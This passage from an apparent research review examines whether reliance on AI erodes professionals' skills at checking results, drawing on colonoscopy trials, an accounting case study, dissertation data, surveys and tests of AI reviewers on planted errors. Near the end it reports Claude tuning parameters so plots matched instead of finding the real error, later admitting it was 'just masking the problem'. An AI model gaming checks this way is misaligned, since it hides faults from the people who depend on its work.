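The two studies also measured different things. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If AI changes doctors' habits, the old habits may return once they stop using it. The Norwegian indicator also leaves out polyps under 5 mm, where dependence on AI may do the most harm. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomised trial in which AI raised detection of adenomas of 5 mm or less from 26.5% to 33.7%, a bigger gain than for larger ones. Doctors who relied on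 AI to find these small growths could miss more of them without affecting the Norwegian figures.

A less encouraging explanation for the result among experienced doctors is that they never came to rely on the AI, so they lost nothing when it was removed. It didn't improve their detection even while it was on, perhaps because they ignored it. Some doctors disliked its sound signal, and Pedersen and colleagues think experienced doctors may have been less enthusiastic about the tool.

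### Three years of alternating use in Japan

A Japanese study weakens the argument that alternating between AI and unaided work causes the harm. In Okumura and colleagues' *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), one hospital put AI in half of its endoscopy rooms from 2021 to 2023. Its doctors worked in both kinds of room, so they kept switching, like the Polish doctors. The analysis covered 4,712 examinations by 53 doctors, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026).

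Detection without AI didn't decline over the three years. Doctors who started with a detection rate of at least 25% improved, while the others stayed about the same. But this doesn't show that AI was harmless, because doctors tend to get better over three years anyway, which could have hidden a loss of skill. The hospital also didn't assign patients to rooms at random. The Japanese team acknowledges in *Reply to Henry and East* that unmeasured differences between patients may have affected its results, and that studies of deskilling in colonoscopy vary too much for firm conclusions.

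Together, the three studies suggest that experienced doctors who keep doing colonoscopies are unlikely to have a large, lasting loss of detection skill. They don't rule out a smaller or temporary loss while the doctors are using AI.

### Accountants who lost their software

These doctors all kept doing the task, but in a case with accountants, software had taken over the work completely. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes what happened when a company withdrew non-AI software that managed its fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery. The accountants had used the software for more than a decade, according to *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026). When it was gone, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

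In fixed-asset accounting, a company might buy a machine for £10,000, expect it to last five years, and charge £2,000 to its accounts each year. If the company sells the machine for £3,000 after three years, when the books still value it at £4,000, it has to stop the yearly charge, remove the machine from the books and record a loss of £1,000. An accountant who does this by hand has to understand each step, while one who types the sale into a program may only need to know which box to fill in.

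Nobody noticed the missing knowledge earlier because the software kept producing the accounts and no one had to use that knowledge. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* therefore describes the deskilling as latent. The Polish clinics could see a change within months because the AI was off on some days, but the accountants had no days without their software.

A later article, *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023), attributes the loss of skill to complacency among both the staff and the company. As people relied more on the software, they paid less attention to it, did less to maintain their skills, and assessed its output less carefully. Each of these makes the others worse, at least in principle. Workers who no longer understand a calculation can't assess its result properly, and if they stop assessing results, they have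 little reason to refresh their understanding.

Penttinen's *Technology-induced erosion of skills* is the closest of these studies to the validator's dilemma, because the people who had lost the skill were still responsible for the work. It argues that losing an obsolete skill is harmless, and even necessary to benefit from the technology, but becomes a problem when workers remain accountable for tasks they don't understand well enough.

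The evidence is weaker than the doctors' figures because it comes from a case study of a single company, and the study did not measure what the accountants could do before the software arrived. Over ten years, newcomers may also have replaced some of the original staff. If so, part of what looks like forgetting was never-skilling, since the newcomers had not learned the skills in the first place.

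### How fast skills fade and whether they return

The speed of the loss seems to depend on what people stop doing. If AI caused the Polish decline, the doctors' attention slipped within about three months, even though they kept practising. The accountants forgot whole procedures, but they had not carried them out for more than a decade, and nobody tested them during that time, so it is unclear when they lost most of the knowledge.

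Physical skills can fade as well. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori cite a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann as evidence that heavy use of automation has weakened airline pilots' manual flying. This fits Bainbridge's prediction that an expert who only monitors a process will lose smooth control of it. In science, the nearest equivalent is probably laboratory work, such as hanging a sapphire crystal, rather than checking a regression.

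Recovery also looks different in the two professions. Among experienced doctors in Norway, detection was close to its original level after the AI was removed, but it had hardly changed while they were using it, so they may have had nothing to recover. The accountants and their company recovered from the disruption using what *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* calls coping strategies. Not every accountant necessarily relearned the work, since a company can cope by finding one person who still knows the procedure.

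### How far this applies to scientists

Endoscopists, like Bainbridge's plant operators, have to notice things as they happen. Scientists usually have time to look again, so a lapse in attention should do less damage in science.

Accountants, like scientists, have time to look things up, but losing their software still caused disruption. Accounting procedures are also standard, so a textbook or a colleague at another company could explain them, whereas a scientist with an unusual dataset may have nobody to ask. But scientists' work is so varied that they have always had to relearn things. An economist might deal with staggered adoption once every few years and have to reread the literature each time, with or without AI. She has less of a practised routine to lose than an endoscopist who does hundreds of similar examinations.

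Laboratories would also find it harder to notice a decline. Colonoscopy has a standard measure of performance, yet it is still unclear after three studies whether doctors got worse. Scientists have no comparable record of how many errors they catch on their own. A research group that gives every analysis to an AI agent is much like the accountants before they lost their software. It may not find out what its members have forgotten until someone disputes a result and they have to defend it themselves.

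## Dissertation data, surveys and interviews on scientific training

Researchers have looked for AI-written text in dissertations and asked scientists and engineers what is happening to their skills. Nobody can say directly whether students who trained with AI are worse at checking results, because there is no record of how many errors scientists catch.

### AI writing in dissertations

The largest source of data is the working paper by Gross and colleagues. They collected the dissertations of about 226,000 people who earned doctorates in science, technology, engineering or mathematics at American universities between 2019 and May 2026. This covers nearly all such graduates, except in engineering, where it covers 85%. They ran every abstract through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text.

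They found no AI writing before 2023. *使用AI撰写论文的博士生不太可能留在学术界* (李, 2026), a Chinese news report on the paper, puts the share of abstracts with AI writing at 1.7% in 2023, 18.8% in 2025 and 29.4% in the first five months of 2026. The highest share was 36%, in mathematics and computer science. *AI Use in STEM and Philosophy Dissertations* (Weinberg, 2026) reports that the same team found a lower share in philosophy, with AI writing in 11.1% of the 2026 dissertations examined so far, up from 1.3% in 2024.

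Fewer than 5% of the 2026 science dissertations disclose AI use. Even if all of those contain AI writing, more than four in five of the dissertations with AI writing don't mention it. Disclosure is no more common in journal articles. Cokyasar's *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) found disclosures in 3.7% of a sample of engineering articles from 2025. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* describes a study that found 76 disclosures among more than 75,000 papers published since 2023, although 70% of the journals had rules on the matter. Few universities have policies that explicitly cover dissertations, so students may not be hiding anything, but examiners usually have to guess how much of the text the student wrote.

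### How far to trust the detector

AI detectors are themselves AI systems, and they differ in method. One common clue, according to Global Times' *As Chinese universities use AI detectors to screen theses*, is perplexity, which measures how predictable the words in a passage are. A language model reads the passage and gives each word a probability, p, based on the words before it. For N words:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

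The perplexity is 4 if the model gives every word a probability of 1/4, and 50 if it gives every word a probability of 1/50. Language models tend to choose likely words, so low perplexity suggests that a text is AI-generated, but it isn't proof, because people can write predictably too. Some detectors have rated passages from classic Chinese literature as more than 80% AI-generated.

Pangram seems to rarely mistake human writing for AI, since it flagged few of the abstracts from 2019 to 2022. In *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don't Like It*, a teacher ran it on 278 pieces of coursework from before ChatGPT, and it rated all of them as human. With no errors in 278 tries, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1%.

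It misses much more than it wrongly flags. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested it on scientific abstracts, and it missed between about 14% and 98% of the AI-written ones, depending on the test conditions. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) explains that companies typically calibrate detectors to avoid false accusations, which can let a lot of AI text through. If false alarms are rare enough to ignore, then:

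true share = share flagged / (1 − share missed)

Of the abstracts, 29% were flagged. The true share would be about 34% if the miss rate were 14%, and 58% if it were 50%, so 29% is more likely to be too low than too high. Students may also be learning to avoid detection. *A Grey Literature Review of Graduate Students' Research Practices and Skills* (2026), a study of online discussions, quotes a student who feared being accused of using AI and so tried to "humanize" prose that no AI had written.

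### Why writing stands in for training

Gross and colleagues can't observe how much effort a student put into her research, so they use writing as a proxy. They argue that people have to state their ideas precisely when they write, and often discover flaws in their logic or method in the process. The economics student, for example, would have to explain in writing why region A is a fair baseline for region B, and might then realise that region A had already adopted the programme. If AI writes the explanation, she may never consider whether the comparison is fair.

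An abstract is only about a page long, and a student who used AI to write it might have written the rest of the dissertation herself. Gross and colleagues therefore also tested a random sample of complete dissertations. They concluded that AI writing in the abstract was a good indicator of AI writing in the full text.

A bigger problem is that AI writing is a poor guide to who did the research. Detectors can't distinguish polishing from generating, so a student who spends months on an analysis and then asks AI to improve her English may be counted as an AI user. Another student could have an AI agent do the whole analysis, describe it in her own words and go undetected. The first case is probably common. Students from non-English-speaking countries are more likely to have AI writing in their dissertations, and respondents to the *A&A community survey on the future of scientific publishing*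 (2026), run for the journal *Astronomy & Astrophysics*, strongly supported using AI for language editing. Some also feared the loss of writing and critical-thinking skills.

Gross and colleagues themselves used Claude to draft parts of their discussion and data appendix, and say they then substantially revised the text. A reader can infer very little from this about how well they understand their data. The same is true of a student who drafts with AI, although she has had less chance to learn the skills that revising requires.

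The dissertation figures are strong evidence that students quickly began letting AI do some of their writing. They are much weaker evidence about analysis or laboratory work, and they don't measure what students can do without AI.

### The link with later careers

Gross and colleagues also matched graduates to their LinkedIn profiles and compared people from the same programme and cohort. 李 reports that, among graduates with a first degree from the United States, those with AI-written abstracts were 17% less likely to enter academia and 16% more likely to enter industry. The link was weaker among graduates with a first degree from elsewhere.

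One possible explanation is that relying on AI left these graduates less prepared for academic research. But Gross also suggests that students who already plan to leave academia may be more willing to use AI, because future employers are unlikely to judge them on their dissertations. A modest difference in willingness would be enough. Suppose that half of 1,000 students want to stay in academia, half want to go into industry, and everyone gets what they want. If 24% of the first group and 31% of the second use AI, the result is:

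| | Used AI | Didn't use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Entered academia | 120 | 380 |
| Entered industry | 155 | 345 |
| Share entering academia | 43.6% | 52.4% |

The AI users in this invented example are 17% less likely to enter academia, even though AI had no effect on anyone's skill or career. The weaker link among foreign-educated graduates also fits this explanation. If many of them use AI mainly to improve their English, their AI use is a poorer indicator of their plans.

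Disruption to American science was also making young researchers reconsider academic careers, according to Agarwal's report for the Association of American Universities on a March 2025 survey of 916 biomedical doctoral students and postdocs. But this disruption would affect both AI users and non-users in the same cohort, so it explains the difference between them only if it affected the users more.

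Physics World's *Using AI boosts scientific productivity and career prospects, finds study* (2026) describes an analysis of 41 million papers that found the opposite association. Scientists who produced AI-augmented research advanced faster than those who didn't, though this may be because ambitious scientists adopt new tools sooner. In any case, holding an academic job is a poor measure of someone's ability to check results, since chemists in industry also have to catch errors. Gross and colleagues acknowledge that their findings can't establish whether AI-assisted writing harmed anyone's research ability.

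### The paradox of supervision at Anthropic

Evidence from inside working research groups is scarcer. In 2025, MIT disowned Aidan Toner-Rodgers's widely cited 2024 paper on AI in a materials laboratory, so it cannot be used as evidence. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) reports on an August 2025 survey of 132 of the company's engineers and researchers, and on interviews with 53 of them.

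Supervising Claude takes the coding skills that people may lose by relying on it, a problem Anthropic calls the "paradox of supervision". One employee worried more about being unable to use AI safely than about being unable to work alone. A security engineer described a clever proposal from Claude that was dangerous in a way only someone with experience would recognise.

Staff also explained how they thought the loss happens. An engineer who tracks down a difficult bug by hand reads a lot of code and documentation unrelated to the bug, but learns how the system works along the way. Claude goes straight to the problem, so the engineer learns less. Another employee used to explore every setting of a new tool but now asks AI how to use it. As a result, they have to ask AI about details they could once recall instantly in conversations with teammates.

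A senior engineer said they mostly used AI when they already knew what the answer should look like, an ability they got from doing software engineering "the hard way". They thought a junior colleague would need a lot of deliberate effort to develop the same ability. This is close to Bainbridge's concern about plants that relied on former manual operators.

Other employees disagreed, for different reasons:

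- One said that AI still required careful thought and had made learning faster.
- One had lost only less important skills, such as making charts, and could still write critical code well.
- One admitted to losing skills but expected to be able to recover them if necessary.
- One rejected the idea of "getting rusty" because it assumes that coding will someday return to the way it was.

The first reply is plausible and fits Shen and Tamkin's finding that programmers who asked for explanations did better than those who only took the code. An experienced engineer may reasonably expect to recover lost skills, but a beginner has none to recover. The point that coding won't go back to how it was addresses the fear of having to work without Claude, but not the fear of being unable to supervise it.

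At the time, more than half of those surveyed said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work. They tended to give Claude tasks whose results were easy to check, which limits the danger. But they also said the boundary between what they delegated and what they kept was moving as the models improved, and by September 2026 Claude was writing most of the company's code.

The answers weren't anonymous, and the respondents worked for the company that makes Claude. That gave them a reason to praise it, so their admissions about losing skills are probably more credible than their claims about productivity. The interviewees were the first 53 people to respond, so they may have held stronger opinions than their colleagues.

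Respondents may answer honestly and still be wrong. Anthropic cites a METR study in which experienced developers overestimated how much AI had sped them up, and the school pupils who practised with AI were too optimistic about how much they had learned. Self-reports are especially weak evidence of never-skilling because it is harder to notice in oneself than deskilling.

### What scientists say about their students

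Data & Society's essay on graduate students, based on conversations with researchers, reports that scientists can now use AI to get results in minutes, where a student would once have needed a week or a month. The essay argues that when a professor tests an idea with AI instead of giving it to a student, the student misses a chance to learn how to turn a vague idea into a research problem. If professors no longer need students' labour, training students becomes a favour that slows the research down.

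One student in the essay is an ecologist who uses computer vision to track fish around coral reefs. The software works unevenly on underwater footage, so her project keeps drifting from studying fish behaviour to improving the software. A better model might give her more of the ecology practice she wants.

Astrophysicists have argued about this more openly than most, partly because so much of their work is data analysis and mathematics. Sokol (2026) interviewed several of them, at the Center for Astrophysics in Massachusetts and elsewhere, for the *Science* feature *The Last Astronomers*. Rodrigo Córdova Rosado, a postdoc, feared that if young researchers never build their own skills, nobody will know how to do anything in 50 years. Minas Karamanis, a postdoc at Berkeley, had argued in a blog post that students prepare for original research by spending hours confused by routine work.

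Rafael Martínez-Galarza, deputy director of the centre's AI group, said he could get results much faster by turning many of the things he discusses with students into prompts, but he wasn't sure he wanted to. He had learned to code and supervise before AI arrived, and thought this let him benefit from the tools without trusting them blindly. He told Sokol about the prompts in private because students had been present at a group discussion the day before, where he kept quiet. Supervisors may say less about replacing students with AI when students can hear them, so public discussions and surveys with named respondents could understate how often it happens.

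The group's head, Cecilia Garraffo, disagreed. She thought astronomers should use whatever tools reach the truth faster, and that holding back so that people can feel they discovered it is a kind of narcissism. Yet her own experience also suggests that training is valuable. She asked Claude and ChatGPT for an exact description of a rotating black hole in an alternative theory of gravity. Claude wrote an impressive-looking paper, but she realised when she read it that it only restated existing ideas in a complicated way. She had worked on such theories with pen and paper early in her career, which presumably helped her see this.

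Sokol offered anonymity to graduate students at the centre, but only one came forward. That student said their peers talked about these issues constantly and used AI agents themselves, but doubted that AI could replace them so easily. Another student asked during the group discussion whether it was "insane" not to see it as such a big issue.

These accounts explain how training could suffer, but they can't show how often it does. Journalists and essayists look for people with something to say, and Sokol did much of his reporting in a group devoted to AI. The scientists' predictions about their students are guesses, because most of those students haven't finished training.

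### Fewer places to learn

Students also lose practice if nobody hires them. *Nature* interviewed more than 40 researchers who use AI, according to the Greek-language Politis report *Τα επιστημονικά επαγγέλματα που απειλεί η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη, σύμφωνα με το Nature*. Many said that demand was already falling for people to write code or do basic data analysis, work that laboratories often gave to doctoral students, postdocs and staff without doctorates. Hannah Wayment-Steele, a computational biologist at Wisconsin, said that five years earlier she would have been glad to hire a research programmer but no longer saw the need.

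Nanshu Lu, an engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, said that hiring of doctoral students and postdocs there had become much more cautious. According to Dnevnik.hr's *I znanstvenici osjećaju nelagodu zbog AI-ja*, a Croatian report on the same interviews, she attributed this partly to uncertain funding and definitely to AI. Her colleague Claus Wilke warned that laboratories might get more research per dollar for a while but cause the supply of trained scientists to collapse.

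Leading American research universities accepted 15% fewer doctoral applicants for autumn 2026, according to the Association of American Universities, while many of them faced cuts or uncertainty in federal funding. Funding is probably the main reason for the drop, and nobody has yet measured how much AI contributed.

Scientists do, however, have an incentive to replace beginners with AI. In *Thoughts on AI in academia*, a researcher in statistical genetics describes giving AI agents nine projects of the kind new doctoral students do while trying out a laboratory, and concludes that the models can now mimic PhD-level abilities. A supervisor could do the same instead of taking on a student. *Astrophysics in the Era of Artificial Intelligence powered by Large Language Models* (2026) claims that astrophysicists have no incentive at all to spend time on novices.

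This differs from never-skilling within a doctorate, because students who get a place might receive excellent training while the number of people able to check results falls. With AI producing more results, each of those people would have more to check.

### The missing measurements of hands-on skill

None of these studies measured bench skills, such as keeping cells alive, aligning a laser or finding the fault in a failed experiment. Gross and colleagues examined text, Anthropic's staff mostly write software, and the interviews record opinions.

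For now, AI may threaten hands-on skill less than coding skill, because a biology student who asks AI to write her abstract still has to do the experiments. But the dissertation data couldn't reveal a decline in hands-on skill, because a student who let a robot run every experiment and one who did them all by hand might use AI to the same extent in their writing.

A practical test could fill this gap by comparing new graduates with people who finished their doctorates before 2023 and trained without AI. The earlier group now has several more years of experience, so the comparison would have to separate the effect of AI from the effect of that experience.

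## Ways of checking a machine result and the skill each needs

Suppose an AI system reports that 8,051 = 83 × 97. Anyone who can multiply can confirm this in a minute. Finding the factors is harder, because someone trying primes in order from 2 would have to rule out 22 of them before reaching 83. The checker needs none of the skill used to find the answer, and if all scientific results were like this, the validator's dilemma would disappear.

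*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* contrasts mathematics, where a proof assistant can check a formal proof in seconds, with the search for new materials. A quantum-mechanical calculation takes hours and gives only a rough guide to whether a material is stable. Making the material can take months, and someone then has to interpret the result before it counts as evidence.

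The job-training study is also hard to check, because the student can't plug "no effect" back into an equation and see whether it fits. But if someone points out the faulty baseline, she can confirm it with a little subtraction. Confirming a particular flaw is often easy, but ruling out all flaws is much harder because the checker has to think of everything that could have gone wrong.

Scientists have several ways to check a result, and each one depends on practice to a different degree.

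| Way of checking | What it catches | What it misses | Can people write the skill down? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference test | Programming mistakes and methods that fail on the test data | Failures that the test data don't trigger | Yes for running the test, less so for choosing it |
| Limiting cases and orders of magnitude | Wrong signs, wrong units, impossible sizes | Wrong answers of a plausible size | Mostly, though a sense of what is plausible comes with experience |
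| Second, independent method | Errors peculiar to one method | Errors in shared data or assumptions | The methods, yes; judging their independence takes experience |
| Repeating the experiment | Flukes and invented results | Faults built into the set-up | Only partly; much of it comes from practice |
| Auditing data and statistics | Invented references, wrong sums, missing records | Correct calculations that answer the wrong question | Mostly |
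| Expert reading | Unfair comparisons and unsupported conclusions | Most planted errors, in the experiments below | Only partly, and short courses help little |
| Second AI system | Many errors in text, mathematics and numbers | Omissions and errors that models share | Yes for the instructions, less so for judging the output |

### Checks against a known answer

In a reference test, the student would run her regression on invented data with a known effect. If she used the figures from the two-region example, the regression would estimate an effect of zero although the programme worked. She would know something was wrong, even if she didn't know why.

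But suppose her invented programme raises employment by 2 points at once and has no further effect. The comparisons between years 1 and 2 and between years 2 and 3 both give 2 − 0 = +2. The regression passes the test but is still wrong for her real data, where the benefits build up over time. Anyone can run the test, but to include growing effects in it, someone has to suspect that they cause trouble. A specialist could write that case down once for everybody, much as crystallographers did with checkCIF.

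A reference test also has to measure the right thing. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) scored three AI tools against a database of 102 articles that use the meteorological term "Spanish plume". The tools extracted text accurately and found all 18 articles that discuss the plume in any depth, but they also put many others in that category. Only 35% of Claude's choices were right, and only 21% of Codex's, which implies that Codex chose about 86 of the 102. Checking only that the important articles were on the list would have missed these errors.

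Limiting cases test a formula where the answer is obvious. In the sapphire formula, 1 / measured Q is the sum of a term for the crystal and a term for the other losses. If the thread and clamp lose no energy, the second term is zero and the measured Q equals the crystal's. A formula with a minus sign between the terms would also pass this test, but it would fail a test with more energy lost through the thread, because it would give a higher measured Q when the value should be lower.

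An order-of-magnitude check works similarly. If 1% of adults took the job-training course, it could directly raise the employment rate by at most 1 percentage point, even if every trainee had been out of work and found a job. An estimate of 6 points would need some other explanation, but the student's estimate of zero would pass the check.

Software can do some of these checks. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and tested twelve AI reviewers on them. They built one of the reviewers, Skepthical, which checks equations with computer algebra and units with a separate program. Skepthical caught 73.8% of the mathematical errors in the astrophysics preprints, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 caught the same share with a one-sentence prompt and no such tools.

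Mathematical complaints were also the least reliable kind. When the leading systems reviewed clean copies of the papers, 30% of their mathematical complaints in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning were false. A user therefore still needs enough mathematics to know which complaints to ignore.

### Doing the work again

The student could also estimate the effect by a second method, comparing each region only with one that hasn't yet adopted the programme. In the two-region example, this gives an effect of 2 points instead of zero. At least one of the methods is therefore wrong, but she still has to work out which.

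Agreement between two methods is useful only if they could have failed separately. For example, if officials counted trainees as employed while they were still on the course, both methods would use the same inflated figures. Spotting this requires knowing how the officials collected the data, which isn't in a statistics textbook.

Repeating an experiment can expose a fluke or an invented result, but not a fault present in both experiments, such as the energy that sapphire crystals lost through the thread and clamp. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* gives an example from battery research, where some measurements of how well a solid conducts ions reflect the shape of the sample rather than the material. A laboratory that used the same sample shape would reproduce the mistake. An experienced researcher may notice that a result looks too clean, or that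 a curve has the wrong shape, without being able to explain fully how they can tell.

### Auditing the data and the statistics

An auditor recalculates the tables, looks up the references and compares the paper with the code and logs. *Position* argues that people should be able to inspect an AI agent's logs and code along the way, not just review its work at the end. It concedes that the speed and volume of the work make this mentally demanding.

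An early evaluation of AI-written research shows that checking it takes several levels of skill. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* (Beel, Kan and Baumgart, 2025) tested a system from a Tokyo start-up that generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote papers. Coding errors stopped 5 of its 12 experiments, and several manuscripts contained invented numbers. Anyone with the logs could find these faults. One experiment was meant to save energy but used more computing resources, which a reader would notice only by remembering the experiment's purpose. The system also labelled micro-batching, a well-established technique, as new, and only someone who knew the field would catch that error. The system ran on GPT-4o, so the failure rate is out of date.

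Programs can do much of the clerical auditing, but their scores on planted errors can overstate how reliable their warnings are. *sciwrite-lint* (2026) describes a checker that found 67 of 68 fake citations and broken cross-references planted in 30 papers, with no false alarms. Its full set of checks produced about 65 warnings per paper on the 27 papers it could process. An AI judge rated 379 of the top warnings and called 60% false and 14% correct. Most of the trouble came from references without a standard identifier, which the program had to look up by title.

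The student's table would pass any audit of this kind, because its arithmetic is correct.

### How well expert readers do

Journals rely on experts to catch what an audit can't, and researchers have tested those experts with deliberately flawed papers. In 1998, Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight errors to a paper and sent it to reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two. None spotted more than five, according to *The Peer Review Process*.

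*Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) reports a trial that randomly assigned reviewers at a medical journal to a workshop, a self-teaching package or no training. A 2008 analysis found that the reviewers caught an average of 2.58 of nine major errors in the first paper, and 2.71 and 3.0 in two later ones. Trained reviewers did better than the control group at first, but ASAPbio, a group that promotes open peer review, notes that the benefit had disappeared six months later.

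Reviewers do no better with errors that nobody planted. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers found only a fifth of the reporting problems in a set of randomised trials.

These counts may understate what reviewers can see, because someone who finds a fatal flaw can recommend rejection without listing the other errors. But that doesn't explain the results of the reviewers who didn't recommend rejection. They found fewer errors than those who did, and fewer than 40% of them noticed the biased randomisation, the error reviewers caught most often.

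The source of this skill is also unclear. *Peer Review* describes a study in which no type of formal training or experience predicted how well people reviewed. This weakens the case for the validator's dilemma, because if doing research teaches people to check it, experienced researchers should be better reviewers. However, everyone in the study was already qualified to review for a journal, so it doesn't show how people who had never done research would perform. *Why training and specialization is needed for peer review* suggests that researchers may start reviewing too late in their careers to learn to do it well. If so, doctoral training matters more, but this is a conjecture.

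Human referees, at least, were therefore never very good at catching errors, and this changes the earlier calculation. In that example, losing all the skilled checkers would raise the share of results that are wrong and uncaught from 2% to 10%. But if the checkers catch only 25% of the errors, the share rises from 7.5% to 10%. Science therefore has less to lose from worse refereeing than the dilemma implies. It may have more to lose from worse checking by authors and supervisors, which the experiments with referees didn't measure. Authors and supervisors can see the data and can stop an error before the paper is submitted.

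### How many errors AI systems find

AI systems have found a much larger share of planted errors than those referees did. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. GPT-5.5 caught 71, and the worst of eleven systems caught 30. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in papers from eight fields, and their best system caught 71.6%. In Zubeldia and colleagues' tests, the best systems caught 70.6% in astrophysics and 81.1% in machine learning.

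The comparison with referees isn't fair, though. The papers and errors were different, and GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on Litvak's ten papers, or about 51 per paper. Roughly seven of those 51 matched planted errors, and a referee who made as many comments might also find more than two errors. Some of the other comments were probably right too, since the papers had flaws of their own, but Litvak didn't check them.

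The scores also depend on how hard the errors are to find. Litvak's first set was so easy that the test was useless. He made it harder by deleting information, such as a sentence explaining how a study had calculated its main outcome.

The choice of model also matters. When Zubeldia and colleagues used a one-sentence prompt to ask for a referee report, GPT-5.5 caught 60.5% of the astrophysics errors, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 caught 36.7% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 11.9%. With 978 lines of instructions, Claude caught 53.3% and Gemini 37.3%, while GPT-5.5's result barely changed. So people can write down some of the skill of checking well enough for a machine to use it.

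A system that can check something won't necessarily do so. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could download the papers a manuscript cited, but it never did in the astrophysics test, even with the long instructions. It caught 26.7% of the citation errors, compared with 46.7% for Skepthical, which has to read the cited papers.

*To Err Is Human* (2025) is more informative about false alarms, because human researchers checked every mistake its AI checker reported. The checker reported 316 mistakes in 60 published AI papers, and the researchers confirmed 263 of them (83.2%), or more than four per paper. They considered only 86 of the confirmed mistakes substantive. The checker also found 60% of 90 planted errors.

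### Whether machines can take over the checking

The case for leaving the checking to machines rests on more than tests with planted errors. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms that human and AI reviewers had made of 82 papers in *Nature* and related journals. The best human reviewer of each paper was right 92.3% of the time, compared with 86.2% for GPT-5.2. But 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms were correct, important and well supported, compared with 48.2% of the best human's. About a quarter of the AI criticisms raised something that no human reviewer had. AI reviews are also cheap, at about 30 cents for each of Litvak's papers with GPT-5.5.

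The AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms per paper, while the humans had no limit. The cap may have improved the AI reviewers' averages by leading them to drop weaker points. Kim and colleagues also found that the models often didn't know the conventions of a subfield or lost track of material in long papers and supplementary files. They conclude that AI should complement human reviewers, not replace them.

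Models with similar training may miss the same errors, which is one objection to relying on machines. Kim and colleagues found that two AI reviewers made the same criticism about 21% of the time, compared with about 3% for two humans. However, these figures measure what the reviewers noticed, not what they missed. Two reviewers who both point out the most serious flaw will overlap even if they miss entirely different errors.

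Nguyen and colleagues' results allow a more direct test. They ran six models in the same reviewing system, and the models caught 71.6%, 68.1%, 55.8%, 52.6%, 45.4% and 33.0% of the planted errors. If the models missed errors independently, the share that all six missed would be:

0.284 × 0.319 × 0.442 × 0.474 × 0.546 × 0.670 ≈ 0.007

All six models missed the same 16.7%, about 24 times the 0.7% expected if their mistakes were unrelated. Using several models still helps, but much less than it would in that case.

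The systems may miss the same errors because some errors are hard for anyone to see, rather than because the systems had similar training. If so, human reviewers would miss some of them too. In Litvak's test, all eleven systems missed the same seven errors, all of which were omissions. For example, he had deleted one paper's statement that it reported every measure and exclusion, and no system asked about it. Litvak thinks a careful reviewer would have asked, but no human reviewers took the test.

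These tests also used existing papers, not research done by AI agents for the tests, so they don't show how often a model misses a mistake that it, or a similar model, would have made.

The other objection is that someone has to judge the checker. This is partly easier than checking the research, because confirming a flaw is easier than finding it. The scientists in Kim and colleagues' study took about seven minutes per rating on average. If an AI checker pointed out the problem with region A, the student could confirm an error she would never have found herself.

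But judging the checker's warnings reveals only its false alarms. To learn what it misses, researchers need to test it on papers with known errors, and they now use AI to build and score those tests. Zubeldia and colleagues had AI models plant the errors and decide which ones each reviewer caught, and a person checked those decisions for only one paper. All three judging models agreed in 93.5% of cases, but that is weak evidence that they were right if they tend to make the same mistakes.

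## Case reports: physicists checking an AI agent's work

Unlike researchers who run tests with planted errors, a scientist who checks an AI agent's new work doesn't know what errors it contains, or whether it contains any. Two physicists have published detailed accounts of such checks, and both found serious errors in work that appeared to be finished.

### A particle-physics calculation in two weeks

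Matthew Schwartz, a theoretical physicist at Harvard, spent the last two weeks of December 2025 supervising Claude Opus 4.5 through a research calculation. His account, Anthropic's *Vibe Physics*, appeared in March 2026. He allowed himself to give Claude written instructions but not to edit its files or paste in his own calculations. He had asked the leading models to produce the whole paper from a single prompt, and they all failed.

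The calculation concerns the spray of particles produced when electrons and positrons collide. The C-parameter describes the shape of the spray with a number between 0, for particles flying out along a single line, and 1, for particles spread evenly in all directions. In the simplest calculation, each collision produces three particles, and C can't exceed 3/4 without a fourth. It reaches 3/4 when the three particles share the energy equally and fly apart at 120° to one another.

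The simplest calculation therefore predicts many collisions just below 3/4 and none above it. The next correction makes this worse because it contains the term ln²(C − 3/4), which grows without limit as C approaches 3/4 from above. The term is about 21 at a distance of 0.01 and about 85 at a distance of 0.0001. Physicists deal with this by also adding the largest terms from all the later corrections. This technique, called resummation, turns the sudden drop into a smooth curve. Schwartz and his collaborators had already used it for two similar measures, and *Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory* (Schwartz, 2026) applies it to C.

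The whole paper depends on a factorisation formula, which splits the problem into parts that physicists can calculate separately. In outline, it combines them like this:

result = initial collision × jet 1 × jet 2 × jet 3 × low-energy radiation

### How Schwartz found the errors

Claude had a 20-page draft by the end of the third day, and by 22 December the draft looked professional. When Schwartz read it properly, he found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots agree instead of finding out why they didn't. When he questioned a term containing ln 3 that looked wrong, Claude replied that it had been "just masking the problem".

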